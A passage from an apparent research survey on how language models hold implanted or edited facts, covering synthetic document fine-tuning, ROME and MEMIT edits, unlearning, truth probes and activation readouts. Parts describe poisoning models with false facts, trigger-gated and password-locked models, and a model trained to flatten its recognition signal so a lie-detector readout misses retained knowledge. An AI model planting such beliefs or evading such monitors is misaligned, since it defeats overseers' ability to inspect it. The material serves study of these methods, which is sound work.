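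Scores on the three tests aren't directly comparable, because the judge followed different rules for answers that mentioned neither version of the fact. In the causal test, the judge was told to generally count such answers as agreement with the true fact. In the Fermi test, it was told to label them ambiguous, and the researchers left them out.

There is good evidence that indirect questions measure something direct questions miss. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents only paraphrased the universe context. More varied documents made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect ones.

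SDF models can also retain knowledge that contradicts a new fact. When the researchers pointed out facts about the world that conflicted with the implanted one, the models usually kept the implanted fact and often gave vague answers about the matter needing "a nuanced understanding". This suggests that the new fact was firmly implanted, but also that related knowledge had not changed to fit it.

### Shifts in neighbouring beliefs

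*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured related beliefs individually after using SDF on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The author trained a truth probe on each model's activations and used its output, between 0 and 1, as a measure of belief. For each of three false facts, the tests included 20 statements that the fact makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated controls. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 would make it more likely that school science curricula changed in 2025.

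The table shows the average change in the probe's output after training.

| False fact | Model | Target | Downstream | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

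In the 8B model, the cake belief shifted a lot but the downstream beliefs did not, as would be expected if the model had learned the claim in isolation. The 3B model seems to have integrated the claim better, but its control beliefs, which were unrelated to the false fact, also shifted, while those in the 8B model stayed largely unchanged. Some of the 3B model's apparent integration may therefore be a general disturbance that happened to move the downstream beliefs in the expected direction.

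Training on false facts also brought the probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements closer together. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake documents. Training on ordinary travel dialogues left it at 0.88, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content isn't the only possible cause. A study that reports shifts in related beliefs needs to show how far unrelated beliefs shifted under the same training.

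### Ripple effects and multi-hop questions

Researchers became interested in these side effects because they were dissatisfied with early tests of editing, which checked rewordings of the edited fact and a few unrelated facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that an edit should also change whatever follows from it. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as the brother's sibling, and it should include the brother when asked about the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson, Prince's full name. Its answers about Prince's mother and his other siblings should stay the same.

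Cohen and colleagues turned these expectations into six criteria and a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. They tested three editing methods on five models and found that the methods often changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most criteria. Results were better on larger models. The best results came from stating the new fact in the prompt.

Two of the criteria involve two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question becomes the subject of the next. These were the hardest for edited models, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). In *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of chained questions, edited versions of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J did much better with two hops than with three or four.

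Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* that what remains of the old fact causes these failures. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Obama to Biden. The edited model names Biden as president but still answers "Michelle" when asked who the president's wife is. They suggested that enough of the link to Obama survives to affect the answer to the second question.

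To test this, they measured how strongly an edited model still favoured the old object on the original prompt:

Retain Score = (D(o) − μ) / σ

D(o) is the logit of the old object, the raw score the model turns into a probability. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits for all possible next tokens. GPT-J edited with ROME gave the original answer to multi-hop questions more often, and the correct answer less often, when the Retain Score was higher.

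The correlation has other possible explanations. Some *MQuAKE* questions depend on several edits, and Zhang and colleagues added up the scores of all the edits in a question, so questions with more edits tend to have higher totals. Edited models do worse on questions with more edits regardless of those scores. A model may also have learned "the president's wife is Michelle" directly from text, as a fact separate from the president being Obama. In that case, the old two-hop answer is weak evidence that the link to Obama survived.

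Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. Their editing method, KELE, raises the new object's probability and lowers the old object's logit whenever the old object ranks among the model's top candidates. It substantially improved multi-hop answers in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The intervention doesn't completely isolate the old fact's effect, though, because lowering the old object's logit also increases the new object's lead over it.

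### Working back to the original answer

Multi-hop questions test whether the new fact leads to the right consequences. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) instead tests whether unchanged facts lead back to the old answer. In its example, an edit moves Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another wizarding school. The model may still place Harry in Gryffindor, which is a house at Hogwarts.

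To find such routes, they ask the unedited model to reason step by step about the fact, break its reasoning into triples and join these into a graph. People check the triples and add missing ones. Each path from Harry to Hogwarts becomes a series of up to five questions, which the researchers put to the model before and after the edit. For a path i with n(i) questions, R(i) is the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the original answer at each step, and R′(i) is the same product after the edit. Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR) is a weighted average of the ratios, with more weight on short paths:

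IFR = Σ [ R′(i) / R(i) ] / √n(i) ÷ Σ 1 / √n(i)

An IFR of 1 means the old paths work as well as before the edit, and 0 means none of them work. A second measure, preservation, is how much of its old probability a fact about another subject keeps after the edit, as an average share.

After AlphaEdit changed Harry's school in Llama 3 8B, the model scored 100% on the standard test of the edit, but 80 of the 100 paths to Hogwarts still worked to some extent. IFR was 0.20 for the direct question and 0.81 for two-step paths.

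The full benchmark contains 1,406 paths but only 24 direct questions, so the figures below for Llama 3 8B come from a small set of edits.

| Method | Edit succeeds | IFR | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 79% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| RECT | 71% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| PRUNE | 88% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| ROME | 83% | 0.13 | 0.69 |

ROME has the best IFR score, but it also did the most damage to surrounding facts. If an edit removes the link between Gryffindor and Hogwarts, the model can no longer use one to reach the other, and IFR falls even though the model has not integrated the edit. Baser and colleagues therefore report IFR alongside a measure of how well surrounding facts are preserved.

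A high IFR is also weaker evidence than it appears that the original fact survives. A reference model that had never learned which school Harry attends, but knew about Gryffindor, could also deduce Hogwarts. By the definition used here, the original answer could therefore be erased and still be deducible. The intact paths do show that the edit hasn't replaced the fact, since the model's other knowledge still supports the old answer.

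The same is true of the cake, since a model can convert the 180°C in European recipes to about 350°F. To tell whether the model deduced 350°F or stored it, an experimenter would have to compare the edited model with one that learned the same recipes and conversions but never saw 350°F linked to cakes.

### Answers and decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how far a changed answer carries over into decisions. They continued training eight models on text containing 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matched models were trained with the true capital in the same places. The direct test compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals as completions of short statements.

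The decision came from a game called Guess the Capital, played on a board of eight cities that includes the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions from memory, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so the choice can change only if the answers change. Exactly four of the questions name one of the two capitals but not the other. The false capital can win only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break.

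The table gives results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Direct test favours false capital | Game picks false capital, after true / false training | Game picks true capital, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

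On the direct test, Qwen3.5-9B had almost completely stopped giving Paris as the answer. In the game, its choices still led to the true capital 96% of the time, as expected if the fact was suppressed rather than replaced.

Part of the gap comes from the design, because the direct prompts, unlike the game questions, resemble the training statements, and the rule corrects for a single wrong answer. But the gap remains without that correction. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 100% on the direct test and 27% to 29% of boards after truthful training.

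Related decisions can also change when the model still answers the direct question correctly. With 500 statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards that switched from the true to the false capital in the 0.5B model, and 12 of 18 in the 1.5B model. In the 0.5B model, the true capital's lead in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, but a pass-or-fail test recorded no change.

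The same study found a similar problem with a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced various kinds of legal action, and police charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 open-ended answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a test that searched for it would have missed the other eight false accounts, just as a search for "350°F" would miss advice that assumes a cooler oven without giving a temperature.

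### Replacements that contradict each other

Some unlearning methods also train the model on a substitute answer, an approach called counterfactual tuning. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that these substitutes often contradict each other. One training passage may give the novelist Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Other contradictions appear only when several claims are combined. For example, a method may change someone's father and grandfather independently and produce an impossible family tree.

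Such data can't teach a coherent replacement, because there is no single new fact for the rest of the model's knowledge to fit. Ye and colleagues compared the weight changes that training on different passages would produce. The changes were in opposing directions for nearly half of the pairs of counterfactual passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

They also measured how much other knowledge each method destroyed:

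Retain Cost = drop in accuracy on other facts / drop in accuracy on the target facts

For Llama 3 8B, basic counterfactual tuning had a Retain Cost of 1.30, meaning it damaged other facts more than its targets. Gradient ascent, which only makes the target text less probable, had a Retain Cost of 0.28. Removing the contradictions from the counterfactual data lowered the Retain Cost of counterfactual tuning, but preparing the data took more computation.

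Ye and colleagues also found that models trained on false substitutes made up more answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they call hallucination spillover. This can produce false positives in a test of integration, because a model more prone to making things up may agree with a false consequence of the new fact without having inferred it.

Extra training can cause collateral damage even when the facts it teaches are true. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It scored only 0.3 points below the model trained on true capitals, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training itself.

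### What failure and success can establish

A model that doesn't use a new fact may have learned it poorly, so the failure doesn't show that the old fact survives. How well a model learns a fact can depend on the training exercise, even without interference from an old fact. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues taught models identical facts through different exercises. The models retained 48% after exercises such as answering questions, but only 17% after translation and 20% after converting text into a structured format.

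Tian and Rizoiu found a more extreme case when they tried to repair a Qwen model that had been trained on false capitals in place of the true ones. After they trained it again on the truth, it preferred the true capital on at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model trained on the truth throughout scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

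In the game, a false capital was chosen on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false capitals did not cause most of these errors. The model answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, so it had largely lost the ability to use its knowledge of the capitals. In a variant where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, most of that ability survived, with game accuracy of 82.7% after correction. Poor use of a fact can thus result from training damage, with neither the true nor the false answer determining the model's output.

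Experimenters can separate these explanations by recording which answer each decision fits. In the cake example, a maintenance budget based on 350°F suggests that the old fact still influences the model, while one based on 400°F or on no particular temperature suggests a weak new fact or a damaged model. Testing each step separately also helps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited step, the unedited step and the combined question. A model that passes both steps but fails the combined question has trouble joining them.

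A useful control is to train the model on the same kind of documents about an invented fact, one for which it has no earlier answer. If the model applies the invented fact as rarely as it applies the new baking temperature, the old temperature isn't needed to explain the failure.

The standard for success is how well a model uses unedited facts, and models don't use those perfectly either. The smallest Qwen model, trained only on true capitals, picked the right city on 56.5% of boards. In other runs with fewer training statements, Llama and Gemma models trained only on true capitals answered every direct question correctly but failed most decisions between two options. If a model applies its unedited knowledge about biscuits in 70% of kitchen tasks, a score of 65% for the new cake temperature is close to normal.

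## What internal states show about the old and the new fact

A behavioural test detects the old answer only if that answer affects what the model writes. A model could still compute the old 350°F on every baking question but discard it before the last layer, and its recipes, budgets and safety advice would all fit the new 450°F. Researchers check for this by reading the model's activations.

Such readings can support three different claims about 350°F, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another:

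- A researcher can decode 350°F from the activations. This is compatible with replacement, since a memory of the old answer may remain.
- The model represents 350°F as true, meaning that the claim produces activations like those of other true statements. This counts against replacement.
- The model uses that representation, so changing it changes the answers. Reading the activations can't establish this. Researchers have to intervene on them.

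### Training and applying a truth probe

A truth probe tests the second claim. Slocum and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They took 200 multiple-choice questions that had nothing to do with the implanted facts. Each question described an entity, such as a Colombian airline, and offered two categories for it, such as company and plant.
2. They added the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, ran the edited Llama 3.3 70B on them, and recorded the vector at the last token in layer 35.
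3. They fitted a logistic regression to these vectors. It computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the recorded vector, and training chooses the direction w and the offset b so that p is near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones.
4. They applied the finished probe to questions about the implanted fact. For the cake, this means adding 350°F to a question about baking temperature in one run and 450°F in another.

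The probe's training data contains no baking questions, so its labels can't teach it which temperature to class as true. Slocum and colleagues also checked that it could tell simple true statements from false ones in other data sets. They counted a success when the probe classed the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

SDF had high success rates on this test for most facts, so the original answers usually no longer resembled true statements. The exceptions were among the egregious facts, so the probe gives much weaker evidence of replacement for the cake than for a plausible falsehood such as the Kansas vote.

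Prompted models also passed the test for most facts, even though a prompt doesn't change the weights. The probe therefore measures what the model represents as true while it processes a particular text. It can't show whether the model would answer 350°F again under another prompt. Adding the warning about false training lowered the prompted models' scores more than the SDF models' scores, so probing under several prompts gives more information than probing under one.

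The probe's results also depend on the format of the statements. When Slocum and colleagues wrote the claims as short chat exchanges instead of multiple-choice answers, the SDF models' scores were more moderate, and the probe often favoured the false answers even in the unedited model. Researchers who tested only the edited model could have mistaken this weakness in the probe for a change of belief.

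### Probes trained to find the implanted facts

An implanted fact can resemble true statements in general and still differ from them in some consistent way. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, this time labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining subject. They repeated this with each subject left out in turn.

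Testing a probe on a new subject is essential because the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so some direction will nearly always separate a few statements about cakes. If that direction also works on a subject outside the probe's training data, the implanted falsehoods must have something in common.

These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the facts about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The model had no original answers about the later events, so only three facts provide evidence that a new fact can replace an old one without leaving a detectable difference. This kind of linear probe failed on those three, but a different probe might succeed.

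A probe may pick out an implanted fact even though the model believes it, because the fact may carry marks of how the model learned it, such as the style of the synthetic documents. This is why Slocum and colleagues included the 20 true facts, which they implanted with documents from the same process. A probe that merely detected synthetic training would class those as false too. When they removed the true facts from the probe's training data, the probe caught more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, although it still largely missed two. SDF therefore leaves marks that a probe can use.

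They also examined what one such probe was measuring, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features that people can label from examples. Some features that strongly influenced the probe responded to conspiracy theories and false claims about history or geography. Others responded to "what if" scenarios, or to things being normal and conventional. The last group is easy to explain, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did. A probe might class 450°F as false only because the documents had presented it as unexpected. The resemblance to hypothetical scenarios is harder to dismiss, because a model can reason from a hypothetical without accepting it. Comparing the implanted facts with surprising but true facts from pretraining would help to separate these explanations.

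Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations on text unrelated to the fact. Slocum and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text before and after synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) and averaged the difference in activations at layer 15. When they translated this average into words, many of the top 20 were about the implanted subject. Adding the average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling the synthetic documents.

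Such a trace shows that the subject has become unusually prominent, but not which answer the model treats as true. In a related test, SDF models brought up the implanted subject about as often when the researchers told them they had recently been trained on some false information as when they were told it was true. Mixing ordinary web text into the training weakened the trace with little loss of belief in the new fact. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened the trace, but it weakened the belief too. A faint trace can therefore result from either mixing in web text or implanting the fact less successfully.

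### Following an answer through the layers

A truth probe gives one reading at one layer. The logit lens gives one at every layer, by applying the model's final output step early. That step multiplies a vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get each token's logit. Leaving out some rescaling, the old answer's lead over the new one at layer l is

d(l) = (u_old − u_new) · h(l)

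Here h(l) is the vector at the last token of the prompt, and u_old and u_new are the rows for the two answers. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and the MLP to the vector, so the change in the lead from one layer to the next is

d(l) − d(l−1) = (u_old − u_new) · (a(l) + m(l))

A researcher can find which layers make 350°F more likely and which make 450°F more likely. If 350°F scored higher than 450°F through the middle layers and fell below it only near the end, this would suggest that the model still retrieves the old answer and then overrides it.

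The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the answer from labelled examples. But the output matrix is suited to vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in a form it can't decode. Also, if a model splits numbers into digits, comparing only the first token of each answer means comparing "3" with "4", and one may score higher for reasons unrelated to oven temperatures.

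In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used the lens to follow well-known facts while further pretraining overwrote them. They paired each fact with a plausible false answer, such as okapi for zebra, and wrote texts about it in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 facts, varying the share of texts that gave the false answer.

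When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answers 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most models gave them more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or more, the rates were between 79% and 91%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

As the share of false texts rose, the share of ambiguous answers fell, from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Churina and colleagues took this as a sign that training had overwritten the original representation, not just made the model uncertain. The fall is evidence against general uncertainty, but a model that had completely suppressed the old answer would also give the new one unambiguously.

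The layer readings address this more directly, though the published examples cover only two questions. The researchers compared a model after 100 training steps, when it still favoured the right answer, with the same model after 11,610 steps:

- For the striped animal related to the horse, both versions favoured "zebra" up to layer 8. At layer 9 the later version switched to "okapi", and the remaining layers strengthened that preference.
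- For the fastest animal, both versions started with a strong preference for "cheetah" over "tiger". The preference weakened through the middle layers of the later version. From about layer 26, the earlier version recovered it and the later version lost it entirely.

The early readings can't support a conclusion of suppression, even though both patterns show the right answer early and a different one later. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token contains only that token, because attention hasn't yet brought in anything from the rest of the question. A strong preference for "cheetah" at that point must come from how the rows for "cheetah" and "tiger" happen to match the last token, not from knowledge about animals. The same offset can persist through several layers. To remove much of it, one could run the lens on a question with the same ending but a different subject and subtract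 the result.

The differences between the two versions of the model are more informative, because both are given the same prompt. They show roughly where training changed the outcome, but not whether undoing the change at that layer would bring back the old answer. Churina and colleagues also say that causal tests still need to be done.

A trajectory also depends on the prompt as well as the fact. In one comparison of prompt formats, a fill-in-the-blank sentence produced the false answer after training with 10% false texts, whereas a direct question did so only at 100%. Between those percentages, the lens could show the new answer ranked above the old one for the fill-in-the-blank sentence but below it for the question.

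### Lost support or added opposition

A model can stop giving an answer because it has lost what supported that answer or because it has gained something that opposes it. As a simplified example, suppose some neurons add 3 nats to the log-odds of 350°F and others subtract 1, for a total of +2. Training could reduce the total to −1 by removing all the support (0 − 1) or by adding 3 nats of opposition (3 − 4). The output would be the same, but in the second case the old support would still be there.

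Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They studied unlearning, so their models lost an old answer without learning a particular new one. The facts came from pretraining and concerned celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. For each neuron, meaning here a single number in a layer's activations, they computed its influence on the original answer:

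A = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the original answer, and ∂P/∂h is how fast P rises as h increases. The neuron supports the answer if A is positive and opposes it if A is negative. The researchers calculated A before and after unlearning, then compared the loss of support with the gain in opposition.

Most of the widely used methods tested on Llama 3.2 3B increased opposition to the old fact considerably more than they reduced support for it. The neurons responsible for the added opposition are called "spurious unlearning neurons". With one method, gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The new opposition appeared mainly in the attention queries and keys, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. This fits Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall, since blocking attention would hide a fact but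 leave the lookup in the MLPs intact.

When unlearning lowers P, every influence score tends to shrink, because the slope ∂P/∂h equals P multiplied by the slope of ln P. This bias may account for some of the apparent loss of support, but the opposition grew despite it. The slope also depends on all the later layers, so a neuron can switch from supporting an answer to opposing it without any change in the weights that feed it. The "spurious" neurons may therefore be old neurons whose output now has a different effect in the later layers.

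To test whether opposition makes forgetting fragile, Yang and colleagues designed SSIUU, a method that penalises growth in opposition during unlearning. They retrained each Llama model on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested it on other forgotten facts it had been getting wrong. Accuracy rose to 68% where the facts had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU (a method that scrambles activations on the chosen topic) and 48% with gradient difference, but only 15% with SSIUU.

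The questions had three options, so a model that guessed would get about 33% right. The first three figures are clearly above that, which suggests that support for the old answers had survived. The SSIUU result is not clearly above 33%, and neither is the 18% for another standard method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), so limiting opposition is not the only way to resist this test. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples produced scores between 13% and 33% on Llama, which guessing could also explain.

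Yang and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare the original answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, the original answer had the higher probability only about 20% of the time in some later layers, compared with 50% expected by chance. A score that far below chance still reveals the answer, because anyone who knew about the unlearning could pick the less probable option. SSIUU brought the score close to 50%.

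The 20% figure rules out erasure as defined here, but not replacement, because a model that has learned 450°F as the correct temperature could be expected to rank 350°F below temperatures it treats as neither true nor false. A suitable comparison would be how low the same model ranks other claims it treats as common mistakes.

### Do hidden states lose a forgotten answer?

Two papers from September 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about unlearned models. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that a model's activations no longer reveal the answer after unlearning, while *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer is still there.

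Dingeto adapted a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. For the cake, the examiner would give the model a question with four temperatures and record the vector at the last token of each option. The readout scores each option by how far its vector points along a "recognition direction":

w = average over known questions of (x_correct − average x_distractor)

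score of option j = x_j · w

The known questions are ones the model answers correctly when nothing leads it to hide the answer. If 350°F is only suppressed, it should get the highest score even when the model answers 450°F. The reference level is how often the readout picks the right option on questions whose answers the model never knew. This was mostly around 0.30 to 0.35, compared with 0.25 by chance.

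The readout worked well on models that had been trained or instructed not to give the right answer. It identified the right option 85% of the time in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared, and 93% of the time in a model that other researchers had locked behind a password. In eight models that were only instructed to answer wrongly, it identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time.

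This last result differs from that of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did change the truth probe's reading. But their prompts argued that the false fact was true, whereas Dingeto told the models to give wrong answers. The two results are consistent if these readouts track what the model treats as true in the current context. The readouts would then expose a model that is lying about 350°F, but not one that has temporarily adopted 450°F from a persuasive prompt.

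Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the signal. Adding the recognition direction to the activations for a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction for the option's letter had no effect. So the signal can influence the answer, but a further test did not show that it is necessary.

Unlearning sharply reduced recognition. On Gemma, RMU lowered it from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. On biology questions in Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO, and unknown questions again scored 0.35. Recognition remained higher in Zephyr 7B, where it fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO.

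Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more flexible readout. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a decoder, a new output matrix that produces the forgotten answers from that layer's vectors. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the other 20%. In one case, an unlearned Llama 2 model gave 2004 as the year of an event in a news story, but the decoder at layer 28 correctly gave 2005. Across three benchmarks, the decoders usually recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own outputs did.

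The table compares the two studies.

| | Dingeto | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of erasure | No prompt, password or trigger recovers the ability | The answer is unrecoverable from outputs and from hidden states |
| Readout | One direction, which picks from given options | A new output matrix for each layer, which writes free text |
| Data used to fit it | Questions the model knows | Most of the questions it was meant to forget |
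| Comparison | Questions the model never knew | The model's own outputs and the model before unlearning |
| Unlearned models | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Zephyr 7B | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, Zephyr 7B |

This comparison resolves much of the disagreement. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge, and training a new decoder is also a form of fine-tuning, though it changes only the readout. The studies overlap on Zephyr, where both tested RMU and NPO on hazardous biology. Dingeto's scores there stayed above the reference levels from the other models, so both studies found that some of the knowledge remained. His clearest cases of loss are Gemma and Qwen, which Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test.

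The papers disagree about what it means when a readout falls to the reference level. Dingeto treats this as evidence that the knowledge has gone, but one of his experiments shows that this inference can be wrong. He trained a model to keep its recognition signal flat unless a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the readout identified the right option 34% of the time, against a reference level of 31%, yet with the trigger the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. The unlearning methods did not train models against his readout in this way, but RMU alters activations directly, so it could disrupt the recognition direction and leave other traces of the answer intact.

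The evidence from Reisizadeh and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because their decoder may supply some of the knowledge it appears to find. One benchmark has 20 questions about each of 20 invented authors. If the researchers split the set by question, most authors would appear in both the training and the test data. A decoder could then learn from one answer that an author writes about Chile and use that to guess the author's birthplace. The study compares the decoders with the models' own outputs, but not with decoders trained on a model that was never trained on these authors.

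Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They correctly observe that if moving a hidden vector in some direction raises every token's score equally, the output probabilities don't change, so the answers don't reveal information along that direction. They then prove a lower limit on how much hidden vectors reveal about the answers across all questions, and an upper limit on how much the output reveals once the question is fixed, but these are different quantities. Because each question has one right answer, a vector that only identifies the question also carries information about its answer in the first sense, even in a model that never learned any of the answers. The proof therefore shows that hidden states can contain traces of a fact that the outputs don't reveal, but it doesn't show that any particular model has kept a fact.

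Researchers could run the missing comparison fairly easily with invented authors. They could fine-tune one model on all the authors and then unlearn some, fine-tune a second model on only the rest, and apply both readouts to each model. If the trained decoder did equally well on the two models, its success would come from its own training. If it did better on the unlearned model while Dingeto's readout showed no difference, the hidden states would still contain the answer in a form that the recognition direction does not capture.

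## Whether steering, prompts or pruning bring the old fact back

A decoder trained on a model's activations may supply some of the knowledge it appears to find in them. Another way to look for the old answer is to change the edited model or its input and see whether the model itself gives that answer again.

Suppose a model answers 450°F, and an experimenter makes a change that contains no information about cakes. If the model then answers 350°F, the number must have come from the network, so the original answer was only suppressed. The result is much weaker evidence if the change does contain information about cakes, because a prompt stating that cakes bake at 350°F would get that answer from nearly any model.

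An intervention can also supply information about the old answer in less obvious ways. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights brings the answer in from outside the edited model. An intervention trained on examples may learn which answers are common, and a common answer is often the right one. Testing it on facts left out of training rules out memorized answers, but not guesses based on which answers are common.

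### What a rank-one edit changes

The mathematics of locate-and-edit methods suggests that old answers could easily survive. If an MLP matrix W returns the value Wk for a key k, a simplified version of ROME makes the key return a chosen value v by changing the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The full method also takes into account how often different keys occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes by

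W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

A key at right angles to k therefore returns the same value as before, and a key that partly overlaps with k receives part of the edit.

In a two-dimensional example, the first number in each value measures support for 350°F and the second measures support for 450°F. The key k = (1, 0) stands for "cake" and q = (0, 1) for "moderate oven". Before the edit, both keys return two units of support for 350°F. The edit is meant to make "cake" return v = (0, 3).

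| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, row by row | (2, 2), (0, 0) | (0, 2), (3, 0) |
| Value for "cake", (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Value for "moderate oven", (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Value for a mixed key, (0.5, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 1.5) |

The edit has completely changed the value for "cake" and left the value for "moderate oven" unchanged. With the mixed key, which a longer prompt might produce, the old answer still scores higher than the new one.

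However, the edit does remove the old value for "cake" from the matrix. W′ would be exactly the same if "cake" had originally returned (5, 0) or (0, 0), so nobody could work out the old value from it. In this idealised case, an intervention can recover 350°F only from other keys, other layers or attention.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that all edits depend on. Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros, the same size as the edited matrix, and each zero removes one weight. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the output close to that of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

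MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once. Here the researchers trained on one batch of 1,000 edits, tested on another, and masked only one of the edited layers. The table gives the results for the unseen edits.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Original more probable than new answer | Top prediction matches unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
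| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer on at most 7% of facts. That a single mask works on so many unseen edits is good evidence that these edits rely on a shared set of weights, whatever fact they change. The mask also repaired some of the damage from ROME in GPT-2 XL, lowering perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7, compared with 17.8 before editing.

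Holmov and colleagues also left the mask on while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They concluded that editing needs the masked weights, which is too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. Removing any tenth of a layer's weights might also hinder editing. The study compares the mask with other pruning rules for reversing edits but not for blocking them, so it doesn't show how much a random mask of the same size would have lowered the success rate.

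### The attention account

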